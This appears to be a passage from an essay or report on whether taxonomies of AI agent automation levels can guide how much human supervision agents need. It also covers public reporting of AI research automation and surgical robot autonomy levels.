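A new model can change an agent's error rate or the kind of mistakes it makes, and a company may replace the model before a three-month study of it ends. Langer and colleagues consider it an open question how often to repeat oversight tests, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one.

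The order of the categories by supervision time should last longer than the times themselves. A new model may halve the time needed to supervise the refund agent, for example, while legal research still takes longer to check. Researchers can test whether the order holds by repeating a small part of the study after an update. If it does, managers can keep using the categories with revised times. A taxonomy whose order changes with every update is a poor basis for planning, even if it did well in the first study.

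Sorting results may stay valid longest if the categories depend on permissions and roles. A payment hold, for example, would stay in the same category after the model changes, while categories based on capability would need new ratings.

### What if the taxonomy has another purpose?

Many taxonomies were not meant for planning supervision. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) treats levels of automation as part of a shared language for designers. Shao and colleagues used their scale to ask 1,500 workers how much human involvement they wanted in their jobs. Equal partnership between person and agent was the most common choice in 45.2 per cent of occupations. That finding can be useful to developers even if the scale does not predict how much time a supervisor needs.

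A taxonomy can also be used for public reporting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report how far they have automated each kind of research task, on a scale from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic has voluntarily published overall shares, reporting that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development work and is not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured. Policymakers can use such figures to track automation over time without knowing how much time each supervisor spends.

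For these uses, the sorting test still matters, because companies' figures aren't comparable if each company interprets "leads" differently. Failing the other five tests wouldn't be a reason to abandon the scale.

The objection fails when someone uses the same level to decide how much supervision to provide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* itself links its automation levels to work by the research organisation RAND that treats an agent's autonomy level as one factor in how much oversight it needs. Lee and colleagues are more careful and consider their surgical levels an incomplete guide to risk, because risk depends on the procedure. A hospital that staffed an operating theatre according to the robot's level alone would be using the scale in a way they had warned about.
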